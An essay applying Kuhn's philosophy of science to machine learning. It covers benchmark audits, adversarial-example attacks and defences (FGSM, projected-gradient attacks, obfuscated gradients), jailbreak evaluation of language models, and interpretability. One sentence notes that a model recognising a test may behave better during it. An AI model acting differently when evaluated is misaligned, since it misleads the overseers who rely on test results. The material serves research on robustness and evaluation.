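Researchers in other parts of AI copied the contests. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how David Aha, then a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online, and researchers began to rank learning algorithms by their results on held-out data. Major conferences gradually came to expect accepted papers to report record scores. Several families of methods competed on these benchmarks during the 1990s and 2000s, and each was popular for a time.

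The ImageNet contest, in which entrants' programs sorted photographs into 1,000 classes, ended this competition. The best error rate in its first two years was 25.8 per cent. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet cut this to 16.4 per cent, about ten points better than the runner-up. Koch and Peterson point out that AlexNet's design was nearly identical to one that Yann LeCun had published in 1989. The difference was size. LeCun's network had three hidden layers and about 10,000 parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and its designers could train it because they used graphics chips. By 2014 nearly every entry used deep learning (neural networks with many layers).

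Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, note that Jürgen Schmidhuber's team had won four computer vision contests with deep networks in the sixteen months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, to much less effect. They think ImageNet's size was an important reason for the difference. In 2010 it had about 1.46 million images, while an older and better-established contest had fewer than 20,000. Researchers took AlexNet's success as a sign that more data and computing power would solve many other problems too. This is very close to what Kuhn meant when he wrote that a paradigm begins as a promise. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine learning researcher interviewed for *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), recalls a stigma around deep learning, and says minds began to change only after striking results on a benchmark that people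 broadly understood.

### Burfoot's verdict

Seventeen months before AlexNet's victory, Burfoot (2011) called AI "a field without a paradigm" in *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science*. He argued that a paradigm has to settle which topics are legitimate and how to judge new results, and supply puzzles that a hard-working researcher has a good chance of solving. AI had no widely accepted definition of intelligence, so its researchers could not agree on what counted as a contribution, and the field progressed only in short spurts within narrow areas.

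Burfoot thought computer chess did have a paradigm, because a new idea counted as progress if it made a program play better, and anyone could easily check whether it did. Chess programs improved steadily from the 1950s until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

Koch and Peterson, by contrast, say that small gains on benchmarks were normal science from the early contests onwards. The two accounts are compatible if speech recognition, like chess, had a local paradigm while AI as a whole had none.

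Burfoot also predicted that if a small community worked only on compressing large collections of English text, its best theory would beat the specialists at translation and parsing. Compressing text well requires predicting it well, and developers now train language models to predict the next word, so he was right about a good deal. But he expected the best theory to describe the structure of text, including rules of grammar, and the models that succeeded are enormous networks that nobody can read as a theory of that kind.

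### How machine learning does on the five tests

Since about 2014, machine learning has looked like a mature field in most respects. The number of schools has fallen. Koch and Peterson found that papers on deep learning rose sharply in 2013 while papers on rival methods held roughly steady, so the rivals' share of a fast-growing field shrank. Deep learning researchers also have their own conference, ICLR, which LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded in 2013 (*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, 2025).

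AlexNet is a good candidate for the shared exemplar. Other researchers could train a similar network and then model new solutions on it by making it deeper or giving it a different kind of data. They rarely have to defend the field's foundations in print. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared LeCun's 1989 network with current ones and concluded that not much had changed at a high level except their size. Results accumulate quickly, partly because researchers got used to publishing their code and data.

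Benchmarks less clearly meet Kuhn's condition that a puzzle have an assured solution, because nobody can prove in advance that a better score is possible. In practice, researchers could count on a larger network trained on more data to do better. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that with this approach "at least you are guaranteed" an improvement. When a benchmark becomes so easy that it no longer separates the best models, somebody makes a harder one. Campolo says that accepting a benchmark sets up a form of puzzle-solving in Kuhn's sense and lets people put their theoretical disputes aside. He adds that nobody can explain from the scores why a community chose that benchmark.

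Electricians had a shared exemplar by the 1750s and got reliable ways to measure their results later. Machine learning researchers, by contrast, had common scoring rules from the late 1980s but no shared exemplar until AlexNet in 2012. In between, people on the same leaderboard were building on quite different achievements. So if deep learning is a paradigm, it is better to date it from AlexNet than from DARPA's contests.

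### A score without a theory

Kuhn expected anyone who measures wavelengths to use optical theory to justify the numbers. Someone who reports an ImageNet score has no comparable theory to show that the score measures object recognition, or to explain why one network scores higher than another.

Machine learning once had more theory of this kind. In 1984 Leslie Valiant worked out when an algorithm could learn something approximately right, with high probability, from limited data and computing time. Vladimir Vapnik's statistical learning theory related a model's accuracy on new data to its simplicity. Deep networks did better as they got bigger, which surprised people who had learned Vapnik's theory. That looks like an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, but most researchers went on to build bigger networks without waiting for a new theory.

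Some machine learning researchers were unhappy with benchmark-driven research. Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht compared deep learning to alchemy in a 2017 prize speech. Yann LeCun responded angrily, mainly because he thought they overrated theory. He said that preferring worse methods because you understand them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer design behind today's language models, ended a 2020 paper by attributing its results to "divine benevolence". François Chollet told Koch and Peterson that he and his colleagues were doing engineering, not science.

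Dotan and Milli argue that a type of model, such as deep learning, functions much like a paradigm. People committed to it choose problems that will extend its scope, look for solutions within it, and blame its failures on a shortage of data or computing power. A model type isn't a theory and doesn't straightforwardly contain hypotheses about the world, so Dotan and Milli ask how much theory a paradigm needs. Masterman had already argued that people can work from a paradigm before they have a theory, so on her view the lack of a theory doesn't rule out a paradigm in machine learning.

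A less favourable reading is that machine learning is a successful technology, not a science, because DARPA and later the big technology companies chose most of its tasks to serve their own needs. Koch and Peterson think AI advanced so fast largely because its researchers gave up choosing their own problems. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, writes that AI has become extraordinarily capable without many of the foundations of a mature science.

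The first reading is right that researchers work much as Kuhn's normal scientists did, and the second is right that they understand a good deal less than the physicists in Kuhn's examples did.

The lack of theory also makes it harder to justify the field's choice of deep learning. Suppose that one method gets 80 per cent of answers right after 1,000 training examples and 85 per cent after a million, while another gets 60 and 95 per cent. Which is better depends on how much data is available. Papers in the 1980s and 1990s often plotted accuracy against the number of examples, but later papers largely replaced these plots with tables of accuracy alone. Dotan and Milli argue that as deep learning rose, researchers came to judge models in settings with plentiful data and computing power, where deep learning does best. They compare this to Kuhn's claim that rival paradigms have different standards.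 It is a fairly mild case, since everyone understood what an error rate was and many researchers switched to deep learning within two years.

*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* describes how the habit then reinforced itself. Benchmarks reward accuracy, which deep learning is very good at achieving, and its models are so opaque that people find it hard to judge them any other way.

### The benchmark audits of 2026

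In 2026, audits of three prominent benchmarks showed that a large share of their tasks did not meet Kuhn's requirements for a puzzle.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether a model can fix software. Each task gives the model a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, and the model succeeds if its code change passes a set of hidden tests. Human programmers have already fixed every bug, so each task has a solution. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers checked 1,699 tasks from an earlier version and kept 500.

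Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent in six months. OpenAI re-examined 138 tasks that one of its models had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4 per cent of the 138 had serious faults. In 35.5 per cent, the tests were so strict that they rejected correct solutions. One set of tests, for example, required a function with a particular name that the task never mentioned. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for features that the task hadn't asked for, and the remaining 5.1 per cent had other problems.

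That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If they are practically impossible, a model that has never seen the answers can score at most about 84 per cent, so most of the room for improvement that seemed to remain did not exist.

Some models had been trained on some of the answers. OpenAI tested models from three companies, including its own, and all of them could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for certain tasks. One OpenAI model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. For one of these, the model had memorized, from the software's release notes, a detail that the hidden tests required. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

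OpenAI then audited SWE-bench Pro, where the best score on 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review relying mainly on AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. If that estimate is right, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must be passing at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these passes are possible because the tests for certain tasks accept incomplete fixes. The earlier audit would mostly have missed such faults, because it looked only at tasks that a model had trouble with.

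FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, had similar trouble. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later the figure was 42 per cent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, leaving 338.

In Kuhn's normal science, when a scientist fails to solve a puzzle, colleagues blame the scientist rather than the puzzle. In benchmark-driven machine learning, the puzzle was often at fault, and finding this out took a lot of checking. Because the problems in SWE-bench Verified had solutions, the faults were mostly in the rules for recognising them.

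But the audits also suggest that programmers and mathematicians agree on more than the faulty tasks imply. Engineers who looked closely could usually tell that a test was unfair, and Epoch AI could repair most of the problems it found. People can agree on whether one bug fix works without having a good explanation of what a score on 500 bug fixes measures.

Benchmark scores are noisy even when the tasks are sound. A score of 80 per cent on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, so a one-point lead is weak evidence by itself. *Position* (2026), which argues that machine learning should value ideas over leaderboard gains, cites evidence that the choice of test set, or random variation between training runs, can affect results more than the difference between two methods does.

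### What safety research inherits

Safety researchers use some of these benchmarks directly. OpenAI says that results like these inform its decisions about safety and deployment, so a faulty coding test can distort those decisions as well as leaderboard rankings.

They have also inherited the format, including leaderboards for safety, some of which rank how well models resist deliberately misleading inputs. Publication is fast because a benchmark score is quick to produce and easy to understand, and Koch and Peterson count this speed as a key reason for the field's rapid growth. Fast publication suits some safety questions much better than others. A researcher can have results ready for the next conference on how often today's models refuse dangerous requests, but it may take years to learn whether a training method still works on far more capable systems.

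A benchmark score is usually an average, which is a poor guide to rare failures. If a model gives dangerous help in response to one request in 10,000, it has about a 90 per cent chance of a perfect score on a benchmark of 1,000 requests. If people send it ten million similar requests a day, it will give dangerous help about 1,000 times a day. Attackers make this worse because they look for the requests that work. A model that recognises a test may also behave better during it than elsewhere.

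It is also doubtful whether safety benchmarks measure safety. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities, such as knowledge and reasoning, and with the computing power used to train them. Many of the safety scores correlated highly with both. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the resulting rise in its safety score as progress on safety, the practice to which the title refers. The paper proposed defining AI safety, within machine learning, as a set of research goals that can be separated empirically from general gains in capability.

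A high correlation with capability doesn't prove that a safety benchmark measures only capability. If the correlation is 0.8, a linear relationship with capability accounts for 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variation in scores. The other 36 per cent could reflect real differences in safety, or it could be noise. To find out, researchers could compare equally capable models that had different safety training. The correlations also come from models released in 2024 or earlier, and may be different for newer ones.

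Some of the overlap is harmless, since a more capable model may misunderstand fewer instructions and so cause fewer accidents. But this improves the model's competence rather than its goals, and it would probably have happened without alignment research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews the argument that benchmarks favour deep learning because scaling reliably raises its scores. A safety benchmark has the same bias if its scores rise with scale, and developers then get credit for scaling they were going to do anyway.

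Machine learning could do without a theory of its benchmark scores partly because people had other ways to check whether a system worked. Anyone who dictated a letter could see whether speech recognition had got the words right. But using a system more capable than its overseers may not show people whether it is aligned, so they would need a much better reason to trust its score.

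## Small-perturbation adversarial examples as a borrowed paradigm

Safety researchers who test models on deliberately misleading inputs took much of their vocabulary and method from a puzzle about image classifiers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made AlexNet classify several ordinary photographs as ostriches by changing them so slightly that people could hardly see the difference. They called the altered images adversarial examples.

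To make an adversarial example, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change to an image that would make the network give it a label of their choice. Over 64 examples, the change averaged about 0.65 per cent of the range from black to white. Random changes do much less damage. When they added so much random noise to handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, a classifier still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly. Changes about a sixteenth as large, chosen to mislead the classifier, reduced its accuracy to zero.

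Other networks shared the flaw. A smaller network misclassified 20 per cent of the digits that had been altered to fool another network, but made no errors on digits with stronger random noise. Some altered images even fooled networks trained on entirely different examples.

Small-perturbation adversarial examples look like an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, because researchers had assumed that a good network would give nearly identical images the same label. They did not cause a crisis in deep learning, because it was working so well on ordinary images, and researchers treated them as a puzzle to solve instead.

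### A limit on each pixel

The puzzle needed a rule about what the attacker may do, and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, supplied a simple one. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so they lose any difference smaller than one step. A classifier has no good reason to respond to changes that small. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore let the attacker change every value in the image, but none by more than a small amount, ε. If δ is the whole change, the rule is

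‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

where the left-hand side means the largest change to any single value.

This rule is the core of a threat model, a statement of what an attacker wants and can do that people use to judge defences. In the usual version, the attacker knows everything about the network and wants it to give a wrong label, no matter which one. A common choice of ε is 8/255, or eight of the 255 steps.

An example shows why such small changes can matter. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of colour photographs, each 32 pixels wide and 32 high, with three colour values per pixel, so each photograph has 3,072 inputs. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each input by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. It labels the photograph "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative.

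- The worst change lowers every input that has a positive weight by ε and raises every input that has a negative weight by ε. All 3,072 changes push the score the same way, so it falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.
- A random change of equal size raises or lowers each input by ε on the toss of a coin. Most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.02.

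If a photograph of a cat scores 0.5, the worst change takes it to −0.46 and the classifier labels it "dog". A random change almost never does this. The gap also widens with the size of the image. If there were four times as many inputs, with weights of the same size, the worst shift would be four times as large but the random one only twice as large.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks share this vulnerability because people design them to behave in fairly linear ways. Their fast gradient sign method, which uses this idea, works out whether raising each input would increase or reduce the network's loss, a measure of its error. It then moves every input by a fixed amount, ε, in the direction that increases the loss. With a much larger ε, a quarter of the range from black to white, one network got 89.4 per cent of altered handwritten digits wrong, although people can still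 read such digits easily.

The linear explanation is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that deep networks are considerably less linear in the direction of the attack than in a random direction, which contradicts the explanation's basic assumption. Theorists were still working on the problem when *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) appeared. But people could use the method without agreeing on why it works, much as electricians could use Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar before anyone had explained why two negative bodies repel.

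### Training against the worst case

The obvious defence is to train a network on altered images with their correct labels. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried this, the error rate on altered digits fell from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. Training with random noise instead left the rate between 86 and 91 per cent.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote attack and defence as a single problem:

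min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's parameters, L the loss, and E the average over images. The attacker solves the inner problem by finding the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. The defender solves the outer problem by choosing parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. If the worst-case loss were close to zero for every image, no permitted change could fool the network.

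In the cat-and-dog example, the attacker's problem has an exact answer, since the worst change always moves the score by 0.96. The defender can respond by training the classifier to give the right answer a lead of more than 0.96, or to use smaller weights. Deep networks have no such formula, so Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change as follows:

1. Start from a random change within the limit.
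2. Move every input a small step in whichever direction increases the loss.
3. Wherever the total change to an input now exceeds ε, cut it back to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times, then train the network on the result.

To check whether this search was missing a much worse change, they restarted it from 100,000 random points for each of several images, and it kept ending at similar levels of loss. They conjectured that no attack relying on the gradient of the loss would do much better. They also publicly challenged other researchers to break their networks.

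On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, their network classified 45.8 per cent of images correctly under their hardest attack of this kind. This robustness came with lower accuracy on unaltered images, 87.3 per cent against 95.2 per cent for an ordinary network. They called the result "still far from satisfactory".

### A very orderly field

Work on this problem soon looked a good deal like normal science. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, surveyed defences against small changes and inferred a common set of rules behind well over fifty papers, many of which didn't state the rules clearly. Gilmer and colleagues saw this as a fault, but it is also what one would expect of people who take their foundations for granted.

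Newcomers had an exemplar they could reproduce in an afternoon. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) describes a shared toolkit that runs the fast gradient sign method with a single command. Newcomers could then copy adversarial training as a solution and improve it by using a larger network, more data or a stronger attack during training.

The puzzle has clear rules, and researchers have some reason to expect a solution. People can still recognise the altered images, so each has a right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues also cited a theorem that a large enough network can represent any function, including one that resists these attacks, though nothing guarantees that training will find that function. This gives researchers less assurance of a solution than Kuhn had in mind, but more than they have for aligning a system more capable than its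 overseers.

People could even use the rules to recognise an impossible result. One paper had reported 70 per cent accuracy when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.7 of its range. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image the same grey, which would fool any classifier.

Researchers later agreed on a standard test as well, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence without manual tuning. The public ranking RobustBench uses it to score defences. In September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* still described AutoAttack as the standard tool.

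### Defences that didn't hold

The early defences that researchers proposed did very badly. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading conference. Seven appeared to work only because they made the gradient useless to an attacker. For example, a defence might pass each image through a filter that has no usable gradient, so the usual search can't find the harmful changes even though they still exist.

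Athalye and colleagues got round the problem by estimating the missing gradients. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Two other defences didn't depend on useless gradients. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47 per cent accuracy under attack, and a variant of it kept 15 per cent under a smaller ε. Gilmer and colleagues counted 18 broken defences by that summer, including these seven.

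Researchers then tried to test each defence with attacks designed specifically against it. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen more defences from leading conferences, whose proposers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate this kind of evaluation, which is a reason to be cautious about any standard test, including AutoAttack. RobustBench partly allows for this by recording the best known result for each model and flagging scores that may be unreliable.

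Researchers responded much as Kuhn says scientists do within a paradigm. They kept the threat model and blamed the failures on the people who had proposed the defences. They also taught the episode to newcomers, as in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), which formally defines obfuscated gradients and retells the story of the 2018 conference. Rival schools don't usually write shared guidelines, but Carlini, who had broken many defences, joined Goodfellow and Mądry, who had proposed some, in writing *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing that other researchers could revise.

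But the failures also expose a weakness in the puzzle. Finding the worst permitted change is so hard in general that researchers can normally test only the attacks they have thought of. A reported score is therefore an upper limit on how robust a network is, and the true figure may be much lower, because a single untested attack could defeat a defence that withstood all the others. Researchers agreed on what would count as a solution well before they could reliably check whether a defence met that standard.

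Scores have nonetheless risen. *Auto-ART* (2026) lists a 2020 model that classifies 65.87 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly under attack at ε = 8/255, about 20 points more than Mądry and colleagues' network scored under a different attack. Carlini's *Initial Query* reproduces an older copy of the RobustBench ranking, in which the best model dates from 2023 and scores 71.07 per cent. That model's training data included 50 million synthetic images. It classifies 93.27 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, so attacks still cause it to misclassify about 22 more images in every hundred.

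The record is now higher, though probably not by much. According to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a newer model ranks first, and the runner-up from the older copy, at 70.69 per cent, is now fifth. Progress had already slowed, from about 20 points between 2017 and 2020 to about 5 in the next three years. *VanillaBench* (2026) counts 98 models on this ranking, none published after 2024. One possible reason is that many researchers had moved on to language models.

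### Who would attack like this?

Gilmer and colleagues thought the whole literature had a more basic problem. Most papers justified their work as a contribution to security, but few real attackers have to start from an image they didn't choose and make changes that nobody can see. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to do this and found no compelling example. Someone who streams a boxing match illegally can crop the picture because his viewers will accept it, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

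Their best example is the stop sign. Many papers raised the concern that someone might subtly alter a sign so that self-driving cars would misread it. It would be much easier to knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and cars have to cope with missing signs anyway.

They also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. Many defences make this attack easier because they reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs. Mądry and colleagues' network gets 12.7 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 images wrong, compared with 4.8 per cent for an ordinary network. An attacker submitting random photographs would therefore get a mistake after about 8 tries on average instead of 21.

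Goodfellow, who was one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with this part and said so in the paper. He thought it also matters how easily an attacker can find an error and repeat it, and that designers should consider how often attackers will be present. Suppose that attacks spoil every image for an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues' network is then more accurate overall only if p, the share of inputs that come from attackers, satisfies

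87.3(1 − p) + 45.8p > 95.2(1 − p),

which means that p must be more than about 15 per cent. A website that people attack constantly might meet this condition, but most uses of image classifiers probably don't.

The usual reply is that the small-change problem was only meant to be a first step. Mądry and colleagues called robustness to small changes a stepping stone, and Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the problem as a toy one on which progress would be easy to measure. An attacker allowed to make any change that leaves the content recognisable can also make a tiny one, so a classifier that fails against tiny changes can't be secure against this stronger attacker either.

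I find this convincing as a defence of the research, but it doesn't show that solving the small problem helps with the larger one. The evidence on that is discouraging. Mądry and colleagues' network for recognising handwritten digits had survived many attempts to break it within the agreed limit. When Gilmer and colleagues changed the background of each image freely but left the digit clear, the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at random also caused an error, after a median of six tries. More recently, *Auto-ART* tested ten models against attackers who could choose among several ways of measuring a small change, and found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points.

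Adversarial training is a good exemplar in that people can reuse the method, but they need to specify a new set of permitted changes each time, and a network trained on one set may have little protection against another. Franklin's analysis of the Leyden jar did better in this respect, because electricians could extend it from glass to a layer of air.

### Language models and the missing ε

Gilmer and colleagues had urged researchers to study more realistic attackers, and those working on language models largely did. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that this change made the problems harder to define, solve and evaluate. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who had broken many of the earlier defences.

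The limit on changes to each pixel made sense because the right answer depends on the image. If an attacker replaces a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog and the classifier labels it "dog", the classifier has made no mistake. The attacker has to stay close to the original image for its label to remain correct. But developers of language models want certain outputs never to appear, whatever the user writes. There is no original text to stay close to, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything, and sometimes let the attacker modify the model too.

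| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker may do | Change each value by at most ε | Usually anything |
| What counts as success | A wrong label | Output that someone judges harmful |
| How researchers find strong attacks | Mostly by following the gradient | Often through human experts |
| What they test | A fixed network that others can download | Often a company's system, which may change without notice |

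Success is hard to measure because "harmful" has no formal definition. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether outputs are harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence that filters outputs in much the same way as that judge can score nearly perfectly and still miss whatever the judge misses. A defence can also look safe by refusing every request, so researchers have to measure how useful the model remains, but they have no single agreed test for that.

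Researchers have carried adversarial training over to language models, but without ε, the bound on the size of a perturbation, they can't define a worst case to train against, so they mostly train on known attacks. Proving that no permitted attack succeeds is also harder, because the proof requires a definition of which attacks are permitted. Rando and colleagues review six research areas and find that success is hard to define in all of them and that attacks are hard to bound in five.

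Some people think the field is making progress, since newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of typical attacks but think resistance to the worst ones has barely improved. Companies also add safeguards around their models, which protect users but make it harder for outsiders to test the system rigorously.

Another reply is that researchers are finally working on the real problem, having chosen not to invent an artificial limit for text. Rando and colleagues answer that papers should be clear about their purpose. Researchers don't need a precise definition of harm to warn the public about a serious weakness. But if they want to advance scientific understanding, they should choose a well-defined smaller problem, as researchers once did with images, because if they can't solve that, they have little hope of solving the general one.

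I think they are right that a narrower problem would make results easier to compare, but a sensible limit is harder to choose for text than for images. Changing every pixel by 3 per cent leaves a cat looking like a cat, while adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A limit on the number of words an attacker may change would be easy to state and check, but Gilmer and colleagues' objection would still apply, since no real attacker would have to obey it.

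## Mechanistic interpretability as a local paradigm

Mechanistic interpretability explains a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. It might therefore reveal problems that attacks on a model miss, since attacks only show how the model behaves on the inputs someone thought to try. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) proposed a programme for this research and used Kuhn to describe the state of the field. Interpretability researchers disagreed about what to study, which methods to use and how to judge the results, and Olah and colleagues found Kuhn's description of preparadigmatic fields "eerily reminiscent" of this. They also called this situation "extraordinary science", though Kuhn kept that term for fields in crisis.

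Some researchers wanted a benchmark for interpretability methods, while others wanted to test whether explanations helped users. Olah and colleagues suggested following natural science instead, with researchers making specific, falsifiable claims about a network, as biologists do about an organism. For example, someone who understands part of a network should be able to predict how editing its weights, the numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another, will change the network's behavior.

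### Features, circuits and universality

The programme depends on three claims:

- Features are the basic units of a network. A feature is something that the network detects, such as a curve or a dog's head, and it corresponds to a direction in the space of neuron activations. In a layer of three neurons, one feature might be the second neuron by itself, and another might be 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the third.
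- Weights connect features into circuits. A circuit is a part of the network that does something recognisable, such as detecting a car from its wheels and windows.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues call this universality.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" acknowledges that its three claims about neural networks are speculative, and compares them with three claims that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, the last of which was badly wrong.

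Their best evidence came from neurons that detect curves in InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs. When they searched for an image that would excite one of these neurons as much as possible, they got curves. When they rotated a photograph that excited it, the neuron gradually stopped responding and the detector for the next orientation started. They could also see from the weights how the neuron detects curves. An earlier, cruder curve detector feeds into the later one through a five-by-five grid of weights, and the positive weights in the grid form a curve. Setting the weights by hand reproduced much of the original neurons' behaviour.

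The evidence for universality was weaker. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in four image classifiers, including AlexNet, but called this evidence anecdotal.

Many neurons were harder to understand. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such neurons polysemantic. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could stand for any of 25 connections between meanings.

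One circuit suggested why polysemantic neurons exist. A neuron in a middle layer detects cars, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. As long as cars and dogs rarely appear together, later layers can distinguish them, and the network needs fewer neurons. Olah and colleagues call this superposition.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in networks small enough to understand completely. Their simplest network works like this:

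1. It receives a list of features, x. Each feature is usually 0, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1.
2. It compresses the list into fewer numbers, h = Wx. Each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature.
3. It tries to recover the list from h by using the same directions: x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), or ReLU(WᵀWx + b). ReLU replaces every negative number with 0, and b is a list of constants, called biases.

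Training adjusts W and b to minimize the squared differences between x and x′. With five features and two dimensions, the network has only 15 parameters, as *Alternative models of superposition* points out.

The network can at best keep two of the five features without ReLU, and it drops the other three. When ReLU is added and each feature is active 5 per cent of the time, it keeps all five by pointing them at the corners of a regular pentagon.

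If each direction has length 1 and the biases are 0, the entries of WᵀW are the cosines of the angles between directions. They are 1 for a feature and itself, cos 72° or about 0.31 for neighbours, and cos 144° or about −0.81 for features that are not neighbours. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network calculates 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. ReLU removes the negative numbers but leaves two false readings of 0.31, which are called interference.

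| Features active, each with a value of 1 | What the network recovers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the network mostly outputs feature 2, which is absent. When all five are active, their directions cancel and it outputs nothing. The pentagon is therefore a bad way to store features that are often active together. If each feature is active half the time, two or more are active together 81 per cent of the time, compared with only 2.3 per cent if each is active 5 per cent of the time.

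When only one feature is active, the pentagon gives a lower average squared error than storing two features and dropping three. The average square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3, so interference with two neighbours produces an error of 2 × 0.31² × 1/3, or about 0.06. A network that stores two features perfectly and ignores the other three loses the active feature three-fifths of the time, so its average error is 3/5 × 1/3 = 0.2. Trained networks reduce the interference further with slightly negative biases, which remove small false readings, and lengthen the feature directions to compensate for the biases.

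A larger network could hold many more features than it has neurons, with much less interference than in the pentagon, because a space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are almost perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their results applied to real networks.

Interference may also help explain adversarial examples, because an attacker can change one feature's reading by adding a little of several others. As superposition formed, the toy networks became more than three times as vulnerable to such attacks, although Elhage and colleagues hesitated to say how much this matters in practice.

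Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated parts of the example, and those at OpenAI reported "very little fuss". Tom McGrath at DeepMind then solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly and found an arrangement that the original paper had missed. Redwood's researchers tried other functions in place of ReLU and got quite different results. This is close to Kuhn's account of how students learn from an exemplar and then model new problems on it.

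The idea that features are directions also survived an apparent counterexample. Martin Wattenberg and colleagues trained a network to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They could read the board from its activations with a small neural network but not with a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum of activations. This suggested that the features were not directions. Chris Olah replied that they might have looked for the wrong features. Neel Nanda later found that the network records each piece as its own or its opponent's, rather than as black or white, and that a linear probe can read this easily. Clairaut had similarly rescued Newton's law of gravitation by finding a mistake in how people had applied it.

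### Sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues knew the features in their toy networks because they had made them up. In a real network, researchers have to find them, and sparse autoencoders became the usual method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first, h, as a longer list, f, in which most entries are 0:

f = ReLU(Ah + a), ĥ = Df + d.

Training chooses the matrices A and D and the constants a and d to minimise

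‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises activity in f, which pushes the autoencoder to use few entries at a time. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. Each entry of f, called a latent, is a candidate feature, and the matching column of D is its direction.

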